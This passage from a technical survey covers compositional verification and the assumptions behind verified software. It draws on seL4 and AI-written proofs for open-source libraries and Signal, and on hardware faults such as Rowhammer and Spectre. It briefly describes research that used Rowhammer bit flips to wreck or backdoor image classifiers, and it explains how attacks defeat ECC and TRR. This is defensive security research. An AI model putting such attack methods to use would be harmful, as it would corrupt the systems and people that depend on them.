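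The rover's developer suspected that the software violated a second property but could not produce a violation. The property required that after one part of the software reads a variable, another part must not read it until the first has cleared it. The component under analysis, together with its locks and the property, had 524 states, while the assumption had seven. The assumption required the first part to take a lock before reading the variable and hold the lock until it had cleared the variable. The design of that part satisfied the assumption, which settled the developer's question.

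In the worst case, the third step takes time exponential in the number of states, though this had little effect in the rover study. Giannakopoulou and colleagues also warn that a correct weakest assumption can be useless, because it may require the environment to hold a lock forever or prevent the component from doing anything. In such cases, the fault is probably in the component.

### Learning an assumption by asking questions

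The weakest assumption covers every possible environment, but an engineer usually has one particular M₂ in mind, for which a simpler assumption may be enough. In 2003 Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu automated the search for such an assumption using L\*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning an unknown set of sequences by querying a teacher. The teacher answers whether particular sequences belong to the set. Once L\* has enough answers, it builds a state machine for the whole set, and the teacher either accepts the machine or returns a sequence on which it is wrong. In this case the set is the weakest assumption of M₁, and a model checker serves as the teacher.

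In *Automated Compositional Verification*, Păsăreanu works through a small example. A component called Input receives an item ("in"), passes it on ("send") and waits for an acknowledgment ("ack"). A component called Output receives the item ("send"), delivers it ("out") and acknowledges it ("ack"). The property is that "in" and "out" alternate, starting with "in". Input is M₁. The assumption may mention only "send", "out" and "ack", because Output cannot observe "in".

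L\* starts with short sequences. For each one, the model checker tests whether Input can violate the property when its surroundings perform exactly that sequence.

| Sequence | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Yes | No item has moved |
| ack | Yes | Input has sent nothing yet, so it cannot take part in an "ack" |
| send | Yes | Input takes in an item and sends it, which is in order |
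| out | No | An item goes out before any has come in |
| out, then anything | No | The violation has already happened |

L\* uses these answers to propose its first candidate assumption, which allows "send" and "ack" in any order and never allows "out". The model checker tests Input under this assumption and finds the violating sequence "in, send, ack, in", where two items have come in and none has gone out. Removing "in", which is not one of the assumption's actions, leaves "send, ack", so L\* learns that the assumption must exclude that sequence.

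After more queries, L\* produces a second candidate, which allows "out" only after a "send" and doesn't allow an "ack" directly after a "send". Under this assumption, Input has the property. The model checker then confirms that Output satisfies the assumption by itself, since Output always delivers an item before acknowledging it. Both premises of the basic rule now hold, so the system has the property.

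If Output had failed that last test, the checker would have produced a sequence that Output can perform but the candidate forbids, and then run Input on it. If Input violated the property, the system would have a real fault. Otherwise, the candidate would have been too strict, and L\* would have had to add the sequence and try again. Each candidate has more states than the one before, and none has more than the weakest assumption, so the search always ends. It often ends early, with an assumption that has fewer states than the weakest one.

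### How often decomposition saves effort

Păsăreanu reports that the learning method worked on software from the Mars Exploration Rover that decides which of several programs may use a resource. For example, the software keeps the rover from driving while it captures an image. The method could handle more than five of these programs, whereas checking the whole system at once ran out of memory. She also notes that learning can take much longer than ordinary model checking and is not always better.

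A more systematic test was discouraging. In *Breaking up is hard to do*, Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008) took a set of systems and properties, split each system into two parts in every possible way, and generated the assumptions automatically. They used two verification tools and made the systems larger by adding copies of repeated tasks. Assume-guarantee reasoning could verify a larger system than a direct check of the whole in only a few cases, and then only a few sizes larger. Since they tried every two-way split, a poor choice of split can't explain the result. They did not test splits into three or more parts, and the tools are now 18 years old.

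Engineers had already learned that the choice of assumption matters a great deal. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) had expected assume-guarantee reasoning to help with large verification problems, but reported in *You assume, we guarantee* that it offered no instant solutions. Success depended on building suitable simplified models of the components, which they had to revise repeatedly.

Abd Elkader later automated a circular rule, in which each component comes with a small state machine that describes it to the other. The two machines have to fit together, so the program cannot learn them separately. Suppose the first component can perform a sequence that its own machine excludes, after steps that the other's machine permits. Then either the first machine must admit the sequence or the second must forbid the steps leading up to it. The program collects these either-or constraints, and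 a solver finds the smallest pair of machines that satisfies them all. In every example that Abd Elkader tried, the two machines together were smaller than the single assumption that L\* produced for the basic rule, and the larger examples also ran significantly faster. This is probably because the assumption in the basic rule must cover everything M₂ could do in any surroundings, whereas each machine in the circular rule has to cover only what its component can do when joined to the other.

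Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, apply the same idea to distributed protocols, which must work for any number of participants and so have no fixed set of states to explore. The usual proof relies on an inductive invariant, a formula that is true at the start, stays true after every step and implies safety. For a large protocol this formula becomes very complicated because every step of the whole system must preserve it. Dardik and Kang give each component a contract and look for an invariant that only that component's steps must preserve. Joining these local invariants with "and" gives an invariant for the whole system. With some human help, they verified an industrial protocol from the database company MongoDB that no automatic method had been able to verify.

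Generating assumptions automatically saves computing time in some systems but not in others. Even when it doesn't, engineers can use the assumptions to find out what a component needs from the others before they assemble the system.

### The quotient: a contract for a missing part

Everything so far requires both components to exist, at least as models. Often one of them doesn't, and an engineer has to write its requirements for a supplier. The *quotient* computes those requirements from the contracts of everything else. Let (A₁, G₁) be the saturated contract for the system and (A₂, G₂) the saturated contract for the parts already in place. The quotient is

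(A₁ ∩ G₂, (G₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(A₁ ∩ G₂))

The first item lets the missing component assume that the system's own assumptions hold and that the existing parts keep their guarantees. The second is the missing component's guarantee, again in saturated form. Whenever those assumptions hold, the component must ensure both the system's guarantee G₁ and the existing parts' assumptions A₂. Incer Romeo and colleagues proved in 2018 that the quotient is the least demanding contract that works. A contract makes the whole system meet its requirement exactly when it refines the quotient.

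Suppose the cooling plant has its sensor and pump but no controller yet. The missing controller may assume readings within 2 °C and a pump that starts within 5 seconds, and it must keep the vessel below 100 °C. If it sends its command when the reading reaches T, the peak temperature is at most T + 2 + 10, so any T below 88 °C is acceptable, including the original 80 °C. Now suppose frequent readings warm the sensor, so it is accurate only if the controller reads it at most ten times a second. The quotient automatically adds this limit to the controller's obligations. An engineer who thought only about the vessel's temperature could easily leave it out.

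Damera and colleagues call such conditions preservation obligations and tested what happens when a designer doesn't receive them. Their simulated warehouse robot had fixed perception, localization and drive components but no local controller. The robot had to follow a 12-meter route and stop at a dock within 90 seconds, never exceeding 0.5 meters per second and staying at least 0.40 meters from a worker who crossed its path. The fixed components contributed three obligations, all limits on how fast the controller may turn the robot. The limits were 1.0 radians per second in general, 0.8 while a person is in view, and 1.0 in the two seconds before any stop.

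The quotient wasn't yet a usable requirement because it was written in terms of the true distance to the worker. The controller receives only a report, which can be 0.40 seconds old and can overstate the distance by 0.30 m. So Damera and colleagues strengthened the quotient into a requirement that the reported distance be at least 0.74 m, plus however far the robot may have moved since the observation, plus 1.5 m for every second the worker may have been approaching. The 0.74 m consists of the required 0.40 m, the 0.30 m of perception error and two small tolerances. At full speed with the oldest permitted report, the minimum reported distance is about 1.64 m. It would be 0.40 m if the requirement were based only on the mission and assumed that the other components were perfect.

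The algebra also doesn't account for the order of cause and effect, so a quotient can require behavior that no real component could produce. The limit on turning before a stop seems to be an example, since the controller would need two seconds' notice of the stop. In this case, the controller could avoid the problem by never turning faster than 0.8 radians per second.

### What the language model chose

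Damera and colleagues gave the job to a language model, Qwen 3.8 with 27 billion parameters, under three kinds of instruction. These were the derived requirement, the mission-only requirement, and a task in ordinary English that stated the mission and all of the other components' limits but left the model to work out the safety margins. They first asked the model to write a whole controller, then a *governor*, which adjusts the commands of an existing route-following program. In six attempts at each, it produced no acceptable controller or governor under any of the three instructions. They then let it choose from a menu of 384 ready-made governors, so the experiment is about selecting a design rather than writing one.

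A test program ran each of the 384 governors through 482 simulated scenarios. With the derived requirement, it accepted 12 governors, and all 12 kept the worker safe even when the other components performed as badly as their contracts allow. With the mission-only requirement, it accepted 112, of which 88 were unsafe under those conditions. The mission-only test could not distinguish the 88 from the 24 safe ones because it simulated the other components as perfect.

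The language model nevertheless made a safe choice the first time under each kind of instruction. To obtain an unsafe one, Damera and colleagues sampled 20 more choices under the mission-only requirement. Three were unsafe, and the team ran the first of these in the full simulation along with the initial safe choices.

| Instruction behind the choice | Safe at the contract limits | Ordinary episodes passed | Edge-case episodes passed | Closest approach to the worker |
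|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derived requirement | Yes | 30 of 30 | 4 of 4 | 1.42 m |
| Mission only, first choice | Yes | 30 of 30 | Not run | 1.57 m |
| Mission only, later sample | No | 30 of 30 | 16 of 22 | 0.14 m |
| Ordinary English | Yes | 30 of 30 | Not run | 1.22 m |

Thirty ordinary episodes did not distinguish the unsafe design from the rest. This isn't surprising, because 30 passes in a row show only that the chance of a violation per episode is below about 9.5%, with 95% confidence. To expose the fault, Damera and colleagues searched for a setting in which the other components were close to their limits but still within their contracts. In that setting, the unsafe design came too close to the worker in 6 of 22 episodes, although it reached the dock every time. Because they searched for this setting, 6 in 22 is not an estimate of how often the robot would fail in an ordinary warehouse.

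The comparison at the edge is also uneven, because the design chosen under the derived requirement ran only four times there. A design that fails 6 times in 22 would pass four episodes in a row about 28% of the time. The 482 scenarios are better evidence for the chosen design, along with its distance from the worker, which never fell below 1.4 m. The experiment also doesn't show that the algebra works better than a well-written task description. The English task contained the same facts as the derived requirement, and the design the model chose under that task was also safe at the contract limits.

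A second test bears more directly on the preservation obligations. Damera and colleagues wrote a controller that spins at 1.2 radians per second before docking. In every scenario, it passed the mission-only test but violated the derived requirement. In the full simulation, the fast turn corrupted the robot's estimate of its position in all 9 episodes, and the robot stopped 0.26 m from the dock and reported success. Their own reference controller had the same kind of fault at first, turning at 1.9 radians per second until the derived requirement ruled that out.

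The derived requirement was sound, but it also excluded safe governors. In an earlier round with 288 of the governors, 24 were safe and the derived requirement admitted only 12, because the strengthened margin was more cautious than necessary. When Damera and colleagues allowed perception reports to be 0.80 seconds old, 12 governors were still safe and the derived requirement admitted none. The mission-only requirement admitted 120 in both cases because it does not depend on the other components.

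The researchers did all of this in simulation and based the contract limits on their own measurements there. For example, the allowance of 1.5 meters per second for the worker's approach is just above the fastest movement they recorded, 1.385. Before judging any design, they ran calibration episodes to check whether the fixed components met their contracts. To resolve the violations they found, they changed four limits and fixed one component. The derived requirement depends on these limits, so it would not cover a real worker who lunged at 2 meters per second.

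They also reversed the roles, fixing the controller and computing a contract for part of the perception system. The quotient required reports to be no more than 0.40 seconds old, with an error of at most 0.30 m. This time the language model did write the code, which matches people detected by the camera to points in a laser scan. The code kept the worker safe in all 30 episodes. But in the first full run, some laser scans had never arrived, a problem that no contract covered. Damera and colleagues added missing scans to their test scenarios, and the model rewrote its code to pass those tests.

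## What published assumption lists contain

Nobody had written down the assumption that all of the warehouse robot's laser scans would arrive, so no contract covered a missing scan. Published proofs have the same weakness, because outsiders can check only the assumptions that the developers thought to list. The developers of the seL4 kernel publish an unusually detailed list. The same concern applies to two results from late 2026, one by Anthropic with the verification company Theorem and one by Google DeepMind, in which AI agents wrote the proofs.

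### The seL4 list, item by item

seL4's main proof shows that the kernel's C code does what its specification describes and nothing else. On some processors, a further proof shows that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so users need not trust the compiler if they build the kernel with the supported settings. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists seven things that these proofs take for granted, then adds two more about logic and tools.

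**Assembly code.** The proof assumes that the kernel's hand-written assembly is correct. There are about 340 lines of it on ARM processors and a similar amount on others, mainly handling kernel entry and exit and direct access to hardware.

The proof starts with a kernel that is already in memory and in a consistent state, so it leaves out the boot code, about 1,200 lines that bring the kernel to that state. The developers once proved an earlier version of this code correct, so the omission is due more to the work involved than to any limit of the method.

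**Cache and address-translation management.** A processor has a data cache and a translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which holds recent translations from programs' addresses to physical ones. The proof assumes that the assembly code manages both correctly and that managing them does not affect the kernel's behavior. This is the only assumption that the developers describe as stated explicitly in formal logic. An auditor can therefore read exactly what the proof requires, but someone still has to check whether a particular chip complies.

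For the assembly code, the boot code and the handling of the cache and TLB, the developers rely on thorough manual review.

**Virtual memory.** The kernel uses virtual memory to protect itself from programs and programs from each other, and the proof fully covers this protection. But virtual memory can also change what happens when the kernel reads or writes. The proof assumes that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs, and the developers justify this by proving a set of conditions on the kernel's behavior. The proof checker confirms each condition but can't detect a missing one. As the developers put it, "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

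**Direct memory access.** Some devices, such as disk controllers, can write to memory without going through the processor. The proof assumes that a system has no such devices or that they never misbehave, for example by overwriting the kernel. An ordinary driver can't break the kernel's security, but the driver of one of these devices can. The developers therefore say that such drivers must be formally verified for the proof to carry over. Verifying them can be a large project for whoever builds the system.

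**Hardware.** The chip must work as the model predicts, within its operating conditions, and nobody may tamper with it.

**Side channels.** The proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could travel. The developers write, "We know this not to be the case." The proof covers storage inside the kernel but not timing, so one program may still learn something about another from how long an operation takes. The kernel's other proofs don't use this assumption, so an auditor checking only whether the kernel follows its specification can ignore it.

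The two remaining items are that the axioms of higher-order logic are consistent and that the proof checker, Isabelle/HOL, checked the proof correctly. Isabelle/HOL has a small trusted core, and a separate program can recheck its proofs. The step from C to machine code also uses two automatic solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, which the developers concede give less assurance. They advise anyone worried about the proof to focus on the first seven items instead.

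The list is not quite exhaustive, although the page presents it that way. It omits Murray and van Oorschot's example of a deployment constraint, that the operator must switch off device interrupts for the information-flow proof to apply. Other conditions are in the theorems themselves. For instance, according to the seL4 project's description of its proofs, confidentiality holds between the kernel's scheduling domains but not between arbitrary threads, and isolated components must not have write access to each other. The proofs also apply only to certain configurations. An auditor therefore has to read the theorem statements and the list of verified configurations as well as the list of assumptions.

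### The proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries. The proofs build on *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. Many open-source projects already maintain a *fuzz harness*, a short program that passes each input to the library.

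Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the method turns a harness into a theorem:

1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor. It also inserts checks that make the program crash if it accesses memory wrongly.
2. Software combines this program with Theorem's formal models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the statement to prove. Nobody writes any part of the statement by hand.
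3. Claude writes a proof for Rocq, a proof assistant, and Rocq checks it. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the statement for the patched version.

The theorem is that the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion, on every input smaller than 64 MB. It holds for every response from the operating system and every memory layout that the model allows. Anthropic and Theorem proved this for 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs in the process. Some of those bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, so proofs with a 1 MB limit could have succeeded with those bugs still in the code. Anyone who needs a higher limit can regenerate the statement, but then has to redo the proof.

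Lim and colleagues divide the trusted base into three parts. The harness and the theorem must express what "correct" is supposed to mean. The models of the processor and of Linux must match real ones. Rocq must be sound, along with the compiler, operating system and hardware that it runs on. Nobody has to read the proofs, which are typically about 600,000 lines each.

The models cover only single-threaded programs that are statically linked, meaning all the code they need is in one file. A library that works in one thread can still fail when two threads change the same data at once. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, lists threads, dynamic linking and abnormal hardware behavior as the risks the proofs don't cover.

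Because the proof is about machine code, someone who runs that exact program doesn't have to trust the compiler, but most people will compile the library for another processor and will have to trust theirs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof about a program for x86 processors, which are much more common than RISC-V processors but harder to model. Users also need the patched version of any library in which Claude fixed a bug.

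### The harness as an assumption

Lim and colleagues object most strongly to the harness. In contract terms, the guarantee is that the library doesn't crash, and the assumption is that other programs use it exactly as the harness does. This assumption is very strong because a typical harness makes one fixed sequence of calls.

They illustrate this with a small invented library that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. Its harness opens a stream, reads up to 64 bytes once and closes the stream. The harness never crashes, and the method can prove it. But another program could follow all the library's rules, open a 64-byte stream and read 40 bytes twice. The library should shorten the second read to the 24 bytes that remain. Instead, it compares the request with the length of the whole stream and, because 40 is less than 64, reads 16 bytes past the end, which is a memory error.

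For 29 of the real libraries, Lim and colleagues measured what share of the functions each library offers appear in its harness. The average was 22.1%. Two libraries were at 100%, two were at zero, and the rest ranged from 0.7% to 85.1%. The compression library zlib was at 58%, and cJSON, which reads the JSON data format, was at 6.5%. This is a rough measure of what the proofs cover. It probably understates how much code they cover, because one call to a function that reads a whole file may run much of the library's code. It also overstates coverage in another respect, because a harness can name every function and still call each in only one way.

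Their alternative is a *verification harness*, which treats the input as a list of instructions and can make calls in any order that the library's rules allow. This leaves a much weaker assumption, that other programs follow the rules. AI agents wrote these harnesses from the libraries' code and documentation, and the researchers reviewed them. On average, the harnesses include 89.3% of a library's functions, and running them as ordinary fuzz tests exposed new bugs. Lim and colleagues offer the theorems about these harnesses as open challenges. The proofs will be harder because they need an inductive invariant, such as "the reading position never passes the end of the stream", that holds after any number of calls.

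A verification harness needs an audit too. Lim and colleagues say theirs covers every well-behaved program, but the printed example for the invented library leaves some out. It never has two streams open at once, which they describe elsewhere as legitimate use. It opens streams of at most 255 bytes and never requests more than 63 bytes, although the buffer holds 64. A proof about this harness would not rule out a bug that needed a full buffer. These restrictions are easy to miss because they come from details such as the size of a variable and don't appear in any list.

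### The proofs for Signal

Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (November 2026) announced that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions. It puts the proof at more than three million lines of Lean, another language for computer-checked proofs, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million. The difference matters little to an auditor, because Lean checks those lines. The auditor has to examine the definitions the proof relies on, including the model of the machine's instructions and the statement of what "secure" means.

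Here too, the proof is about a harness. According to EconoTimes, the compiled program covers only one-to-one sessions and messages, while Signal's full software library does more. Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs show the code meets the security properties the team specified, and that DeepMind has published the files. Outsiders can therefore rerun the check and read the definitions.

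Encryption adds a kind of assumption that neither seL4 nor the 123 libraries needed. A proof can show that code implements an encryption method correctly, but secrecy also depends on certain mathematical problems being too hard for an attacker to solve, and nobody has proved that they are. Cryptographers believe they are because many people have tried to solve them and failed, but an auditor who understands every machine instruction may be unable to judge that evidence.

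### Whether a list shows an auditor where to look

The seL4 project has the longest record to judge by. Its developers report no functional defects in the kernel's 10,000 lines of verified code since they completed the proof in 2009. In that time, they found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. An auditor using the list would have known to check all of these, and would have had much less code to read, since the assembly and boot code together come to only about 1,500 lines. The developers are reporting on their own work and don't say how many defects they found, and a mistake in the specification wouldn't count as a functional defect. Still, it is hard to explain why they found defects in every unverified class but no functional defects in the verified code unless the proof works and the list is mostly right.

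Other verified programs show the same pattern. Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) and traced the bugs they found to violated assumptions about the parts surrounding the verified code. A 2026 post on kirancodes.me describes bugs in lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. The bugs were in an unverified parser and in the runtime, the supporting code that the proofs rely on.

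These lists can also be incomplete. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed the formal verification of parts of Succinct's SP1 Hypercube. Its review describes the known limitations, along with gaps that were unknown until reviewers recently found them and told Succinct.

Computing the list of assumptions is one way to avoid oversights. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof, written with AI agents, about the small operating system xv6. The project contains about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. To find the part that readers must trust, the researchers used a Rocq command that traces every definition the theorem statements depend on. The command finds only what is already in the logic, so its output will never include an assumption such as "the chip stays within its temperature range".

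Even a complete list doesn't show which assumptions are likely to fail. "The hardware works correctly" is one sentence, but it covers an entire chip, which almost no reader can inspect, while one specialist can read 340 lines of assembly. Some assumptions can at least be tested. OpenNET reports that Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it matches a formal description of the language's behavior. The description might have been wrong, so the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the roughly 850 programs that behaved differently all did so because of known edge cases.

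The table compares the three results by type of assumption and suggests who could check each one.

| Item | seL4 | Anthropic and Theorem | AlphaProof Code for Signal | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "correct" | The kernel's specification and security properties | No crash in the harness on inputs under 64 MB | The security properties that the team specified | Engineers who know how people will use the software |
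| Software left out | Assembly, boot code, unverified configurations | Uses of the library that differ from the harness; multiple threads; dynamic linking | The rest of Signal's library | Programmers with the source code, by review and testing |
| Model of the machine | Omits timing and the effects of caches | RISC-V processor and single-threaded Linux process | Machine instructions | Processor specialists, by comparing the model with real chips |
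| Physical hardware | Works as modeled; devices do not corrupt memory | Works as modeled | Works as modeled | Chip makers, and operators for temperature and tampering |
| Hard mathematical problems | None | None | An attacker cannot solve them | Cryptographers, who can look for attacks but cannot rule them out |
| Proof checker | Isabelle/HOL, plus other tools for machine code | Rocq | Lean | Anyone who can rerun the proof, ideally with a second checker |

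## Hardware that does not behave as the proof assumes

The proofs for seL4, the open-source libraries and Signal all assume that the hardware works as modeled. This assumption combines separate premises about memory, processors, attached devices and power supplies, and researchers have found each of them false on some real machines. A false premise doesn't necessarily destroy every guarantee. As Murray and van Oorschot point out, a model has to match reality only in ways relevant to the property being proved, so a leak that breaks a guarantee of secrecy may not affect a guarantee of correct arithmetic.

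### Memory that changes without a write

A computer's main memory (DRAM) stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells sit in closely packed rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every row at regular intervals. In an effect called Rowhammer, repeatedly accessing one row speeds up the leakage in nearby rows, and a cell that loses too much charge before its next refresh changes its value. The physics of this effect is not settled. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (Mutlu, 2026) reports that earlier device-level models do not explain all the main experimental results.

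Almost every software proof assumes that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it, and Rowhammer breaks that assumption. A kernel keeps its code and the tables that control memory access in DRAM, so one flipped bit can give a program access to another's data. Correctness, integrity and confidentiality can all fail at once. seL4's developers note that their proof's predictions also do not apply if a cosmic ray changes memory. Checks made on another machine still work. For example, a sound computer can still detect that Rowhammer altered a message by checking its digital signature.

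Memory makers responded with target row refresh (TRR), circuitry that looks for heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbors early. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) worked out how TRR behaves in DDR5, the current generation of computer memory, and caused bit flips on all 15 devices they tested. They gained full control of a production system with default settings in as little as 109 seconds. The trade publication SecurityWeek reports that all 15 devices came from one maker, SK Hynix, so the result isn't a failure rate for DDR5 in general. Tripling the refresh rate stopped the attack but reduced performance by 8.4%.

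Measurements on graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large AI models, went out of date within a year. *GPUHammer* (2025) described the first successful attack, with eight bit flips across four memory banks of an Nvidia RTX A6000, or about 16 per gigabyte. Hu, Brown and colleagues, in *GDDRHammer*, then tested 17 cards of the same model and found flips on 16, averaging 1,032 per gigabyte. In August 2026 the *GPUHammer* team published a stronger attack, GPUThor, which caused between 72,000 and 377,552 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). The researchers had found more effective ways to access the same kind of memory. Differences between individual cards can't explain an increase this large, since the 16 vulnerable cards in the *GDDRHammer* test ranged only from 233 to 4,051 flips per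 gigabyte.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the team found no bit flips on GDDR7 or on HBM, the memory in most data-center AI chips. This is only partly reassuring, because after *GPUHammer* some people had also concluded that the older graphics memory was highly resistant.

In the *GPUHammer* experiments, a single bit flip cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, as SecurityWeek reported. The flip changed the exponent of one of the model's weights, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*. In the 16-bit number format common in AI, flipping the top exponent bit turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, which then dominates the calculations that use it. Any guarantee about a network's error rate therefore assumes that its weights stay as they were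 during testing.

Repeating the accuracy test would expose damage on that scale but might miss a subtler change. *ROBBIN* (Fei, 2026) used Rowhammer to plant a backdoor in two small image classifiers. The classifiers then produced the attacker's result on close to 90% of inputs containing the trigger, while their accuracy on normal inputs stayed above 83%.

### What the memory repairs assume

In July 2025 Nvidia told customers that turning on error-correcting code (ECC) memory mitigates Rowhammer. ECC stores extra check bits with each block of data. On the cards concerned, it corrects one flipped bit in a block and detects two, but three can make it change the block to a wrong value without reporting an error. A proof that relies on ECC therefore no longer has to assume that memory cells never change without a write, but it must still assume that no block collects too many flips. *Rowhammer*,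 written for Intel by Cojocar and Leong (2026), says that ECC was designed for random faults, which deliberate attacks need not resemble.

The weaker premise can fail quickly as flips become more frequent. If each bit flips independently with a small probability p, the chance of k flips in one block is roughly proportional to pᵏ. An attack that causes 500 times as many flips then causes about 250,000 times as many double flips and 125 million times as many triple flips. Real flips aren't fully independent, but double and triple flips still increase faster than single flips. The Hacker News reports that with ECC off, the GPUThor team found 387 double flips and two triple flips within 16-byte blocks. The Next Web gives the same counts with ECC on, which is less plausible because ECC would have corrected or reported most flips before anyone could count them.

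With ECC on, a day of hammering one bank of an A6000 produced 11 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one wrong value that went undetected. Each detected error stops every job on the card until someone resets the card. ECC thus turned most of the corruption into crashes, which protects the accuracy of results but makes the card less available. It did not stop the researchers from taking over the host computer.

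Cojocar and Leong discuss several other repairs, as does Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem*. Each replaces the original premise with another one:

| Repair | New assumption | Known difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| TRR inside the memory chip | The chip notices every dangerous access pattern in time | Attackers have found patterns it misses, and outsiders can't easily inspect it |
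| Early refresh by the memory controller | The controller knows which rows are physical neighbors | Chips rearrange row addresses and replace defective rows with spares |
| ECC | No block collects more flips than the code can handle | Attackers can cause flips that random faults would almost never produce |
| Encrypting memory | An altered block will not go unnoticed | Encryption needs a cryptographic integrity check as well |
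| Counting every row's activations | The limit is low enough for the weakest cell, and chip and controller cooperate | Current DDR5 systems lack support for it |

Per-row activation counting is the most promising of these because it doesn't require guessing which rows an attacker will use. The memory counts how often the system activates each row and raises an alert when a count gets too high. But someone still has to choose the limit from physical measurements. Hu and colleagues cite first bit flips after about 139,000 activations in DDR3 memory, 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in one low-power type, so a limit that is safe for one generation may be far too high for the next. Buyers have seldom had such evidence about their own memory. Cojocar and Leong say that validating memory for a platform has not normally included testing for Rowhammer resistance, although Intel now works with independent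 laboratories that do this testing.

### Whether a bit flip refutes a proof

If an attacker uses Rowhammer to take over a computer with a formally verified kernel, the theorem is still true of its model, as with Spectre. The attack succeeds because the machine did not behave as the model assumes: a memory cell changed without a write.

One can check this by repeating the attack inside the model. Reading a row a million times there leaves every other row unchanged, so the attacker gains nothing, as the theorem predicts. If the attack succeeded inside the model, the proof checker or the logic would be faulty.

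The attack does refute the empirical claim that this computer keeps its programs apart, and a vendor who made that claim can't defend it by pointing out that the theorem is still true. If a premise is false of every machine that customers own, the theorem doesn't apply to any of those machines. How much that matters depends on whether researchers can replace the premise with a true one and still prove something useful. This is hard for Rowhammer, because few programs work correctly if any bit may change at any time, but researchers have had more success with information leaks.

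### Leaks outside the model

Spectre breaks the assumption that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel. It exploits reads that a processor makes before a length check finishes, based on a prediction of which way the program will branch. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, leaving the registers and memory as its manual specifies. But the reads leave traces in the cache, which a program can detect because cached data takes less time to read.

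Proofs of correctness and integrity still hold under Spectre because the processor still computes the right results, but proofs of confidentiality no longer apply to the real machine. The proofs that still hold may not reassure the computer's owner much, since an attacker who reads a password through the cache can log in and change files without violating the kernel's integrity theorem.

*Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom, Chothia and Heiser, 2019) proposes an operating-system defense against timing channels and implements it in seL4. When the kernel switches between security domains, it clears the small caches and the record of past branches, which one domain could otherwise use to learn about another. It gives each domain its own portion of the larger shared caches and its own copy of the kernel. It also makes every switch take the same time, so that a domain can't learn anything from how long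 the clearing takes. Proofs about storage alone can't show that any of these measures are needed. Murray and van Oorschot note that the scheduler the seL4 team introduced to prove the absence of storage channels might have created timing channels.

Time protection assumes that the processor lets the kernel clear or divide everything that domains share. Wistoff and colleagues (2021) tested this on an open-source RISC-V processor and found that software alone could not reset it adequately. Adding one instruction to the processor closed all five timing channels they had tested, but an operating-system developer can't add an instruction to a commercial chip. Time protection also doesn't protect secrets inside a single domain, such as a browser process that runs code from an untrusted website.

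*Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, by Guarnieri, Köpf, Reineke and Vila (2021), takes a different approach and specifies what a processor may leak. For a program p that starts in state s, the contract defines a trace C(p, s), which lists everything an attacker may learn. Let H(p, s) be what the attacker can actually observe on the hardware, with caches and predictors starting in a fixed condition. The processor satisfies the contract if, for every program p and every pair of states s and s′,

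C(p, s) = C(p, s′) ⇒ H(p, s) = H(p, s′)

If two starting states produce the same contract trace, an attacker can't tell them apart on the hardware. The programmer then only has to prove that changing a secret never changes the trace. The processor's guarantee discharges the program's assumption about leaks, as in the basic assume-guarantee rule.

Suppose a program checks that an index is within an array, reads the number stored there and uses that number as the address of a second read. The index is one place past the end of the array, where a secret, either 3 or 7, is stored. Under one possible contract, the trace lists only the instructions and addresses on the correct path. The check fails, so neither read happens and the trace is the same for both secrets. Under a weaker contract, the trace also lists addresses on wrongly guessed paths. It then contains address 3 or 7, depending on the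 secret, so the program is not secure under this contract until the programmer adds a barrier that stops the processor from reading ahead.

An ordinary processor that speculates freely can satisfy only the weaker of these contracts, which leaves programmers with more work to secure their software. The stronger one reduces that work but requires chip designers to restrict speculation, which usually slows the processor. Guarnieri and colleagues used a simplified processor model to prove which contracts several hardware defenses satisfy.

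Someone has to establish that a real chip satisfies its contract. *Revizor* (Oleksenko and colleagues, 2022) runs random programs on commercial processors and looks for two inputs with the same contract trace but different observable effects. It rediscovered Spectre and found several previously unknown variants. Such tests can prove that a processor violates a contract, but not that it satisfies one. Zilong Wang and colleagues (2023) used the circuit designs of three open-source RISC-V processors to prove that they satisfy their contracts. Those proofs assume that the manufactured chip matches the design and that the attacker observes nothing outside H, such as the chip's power consumption.

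### Devices that reach memory directly

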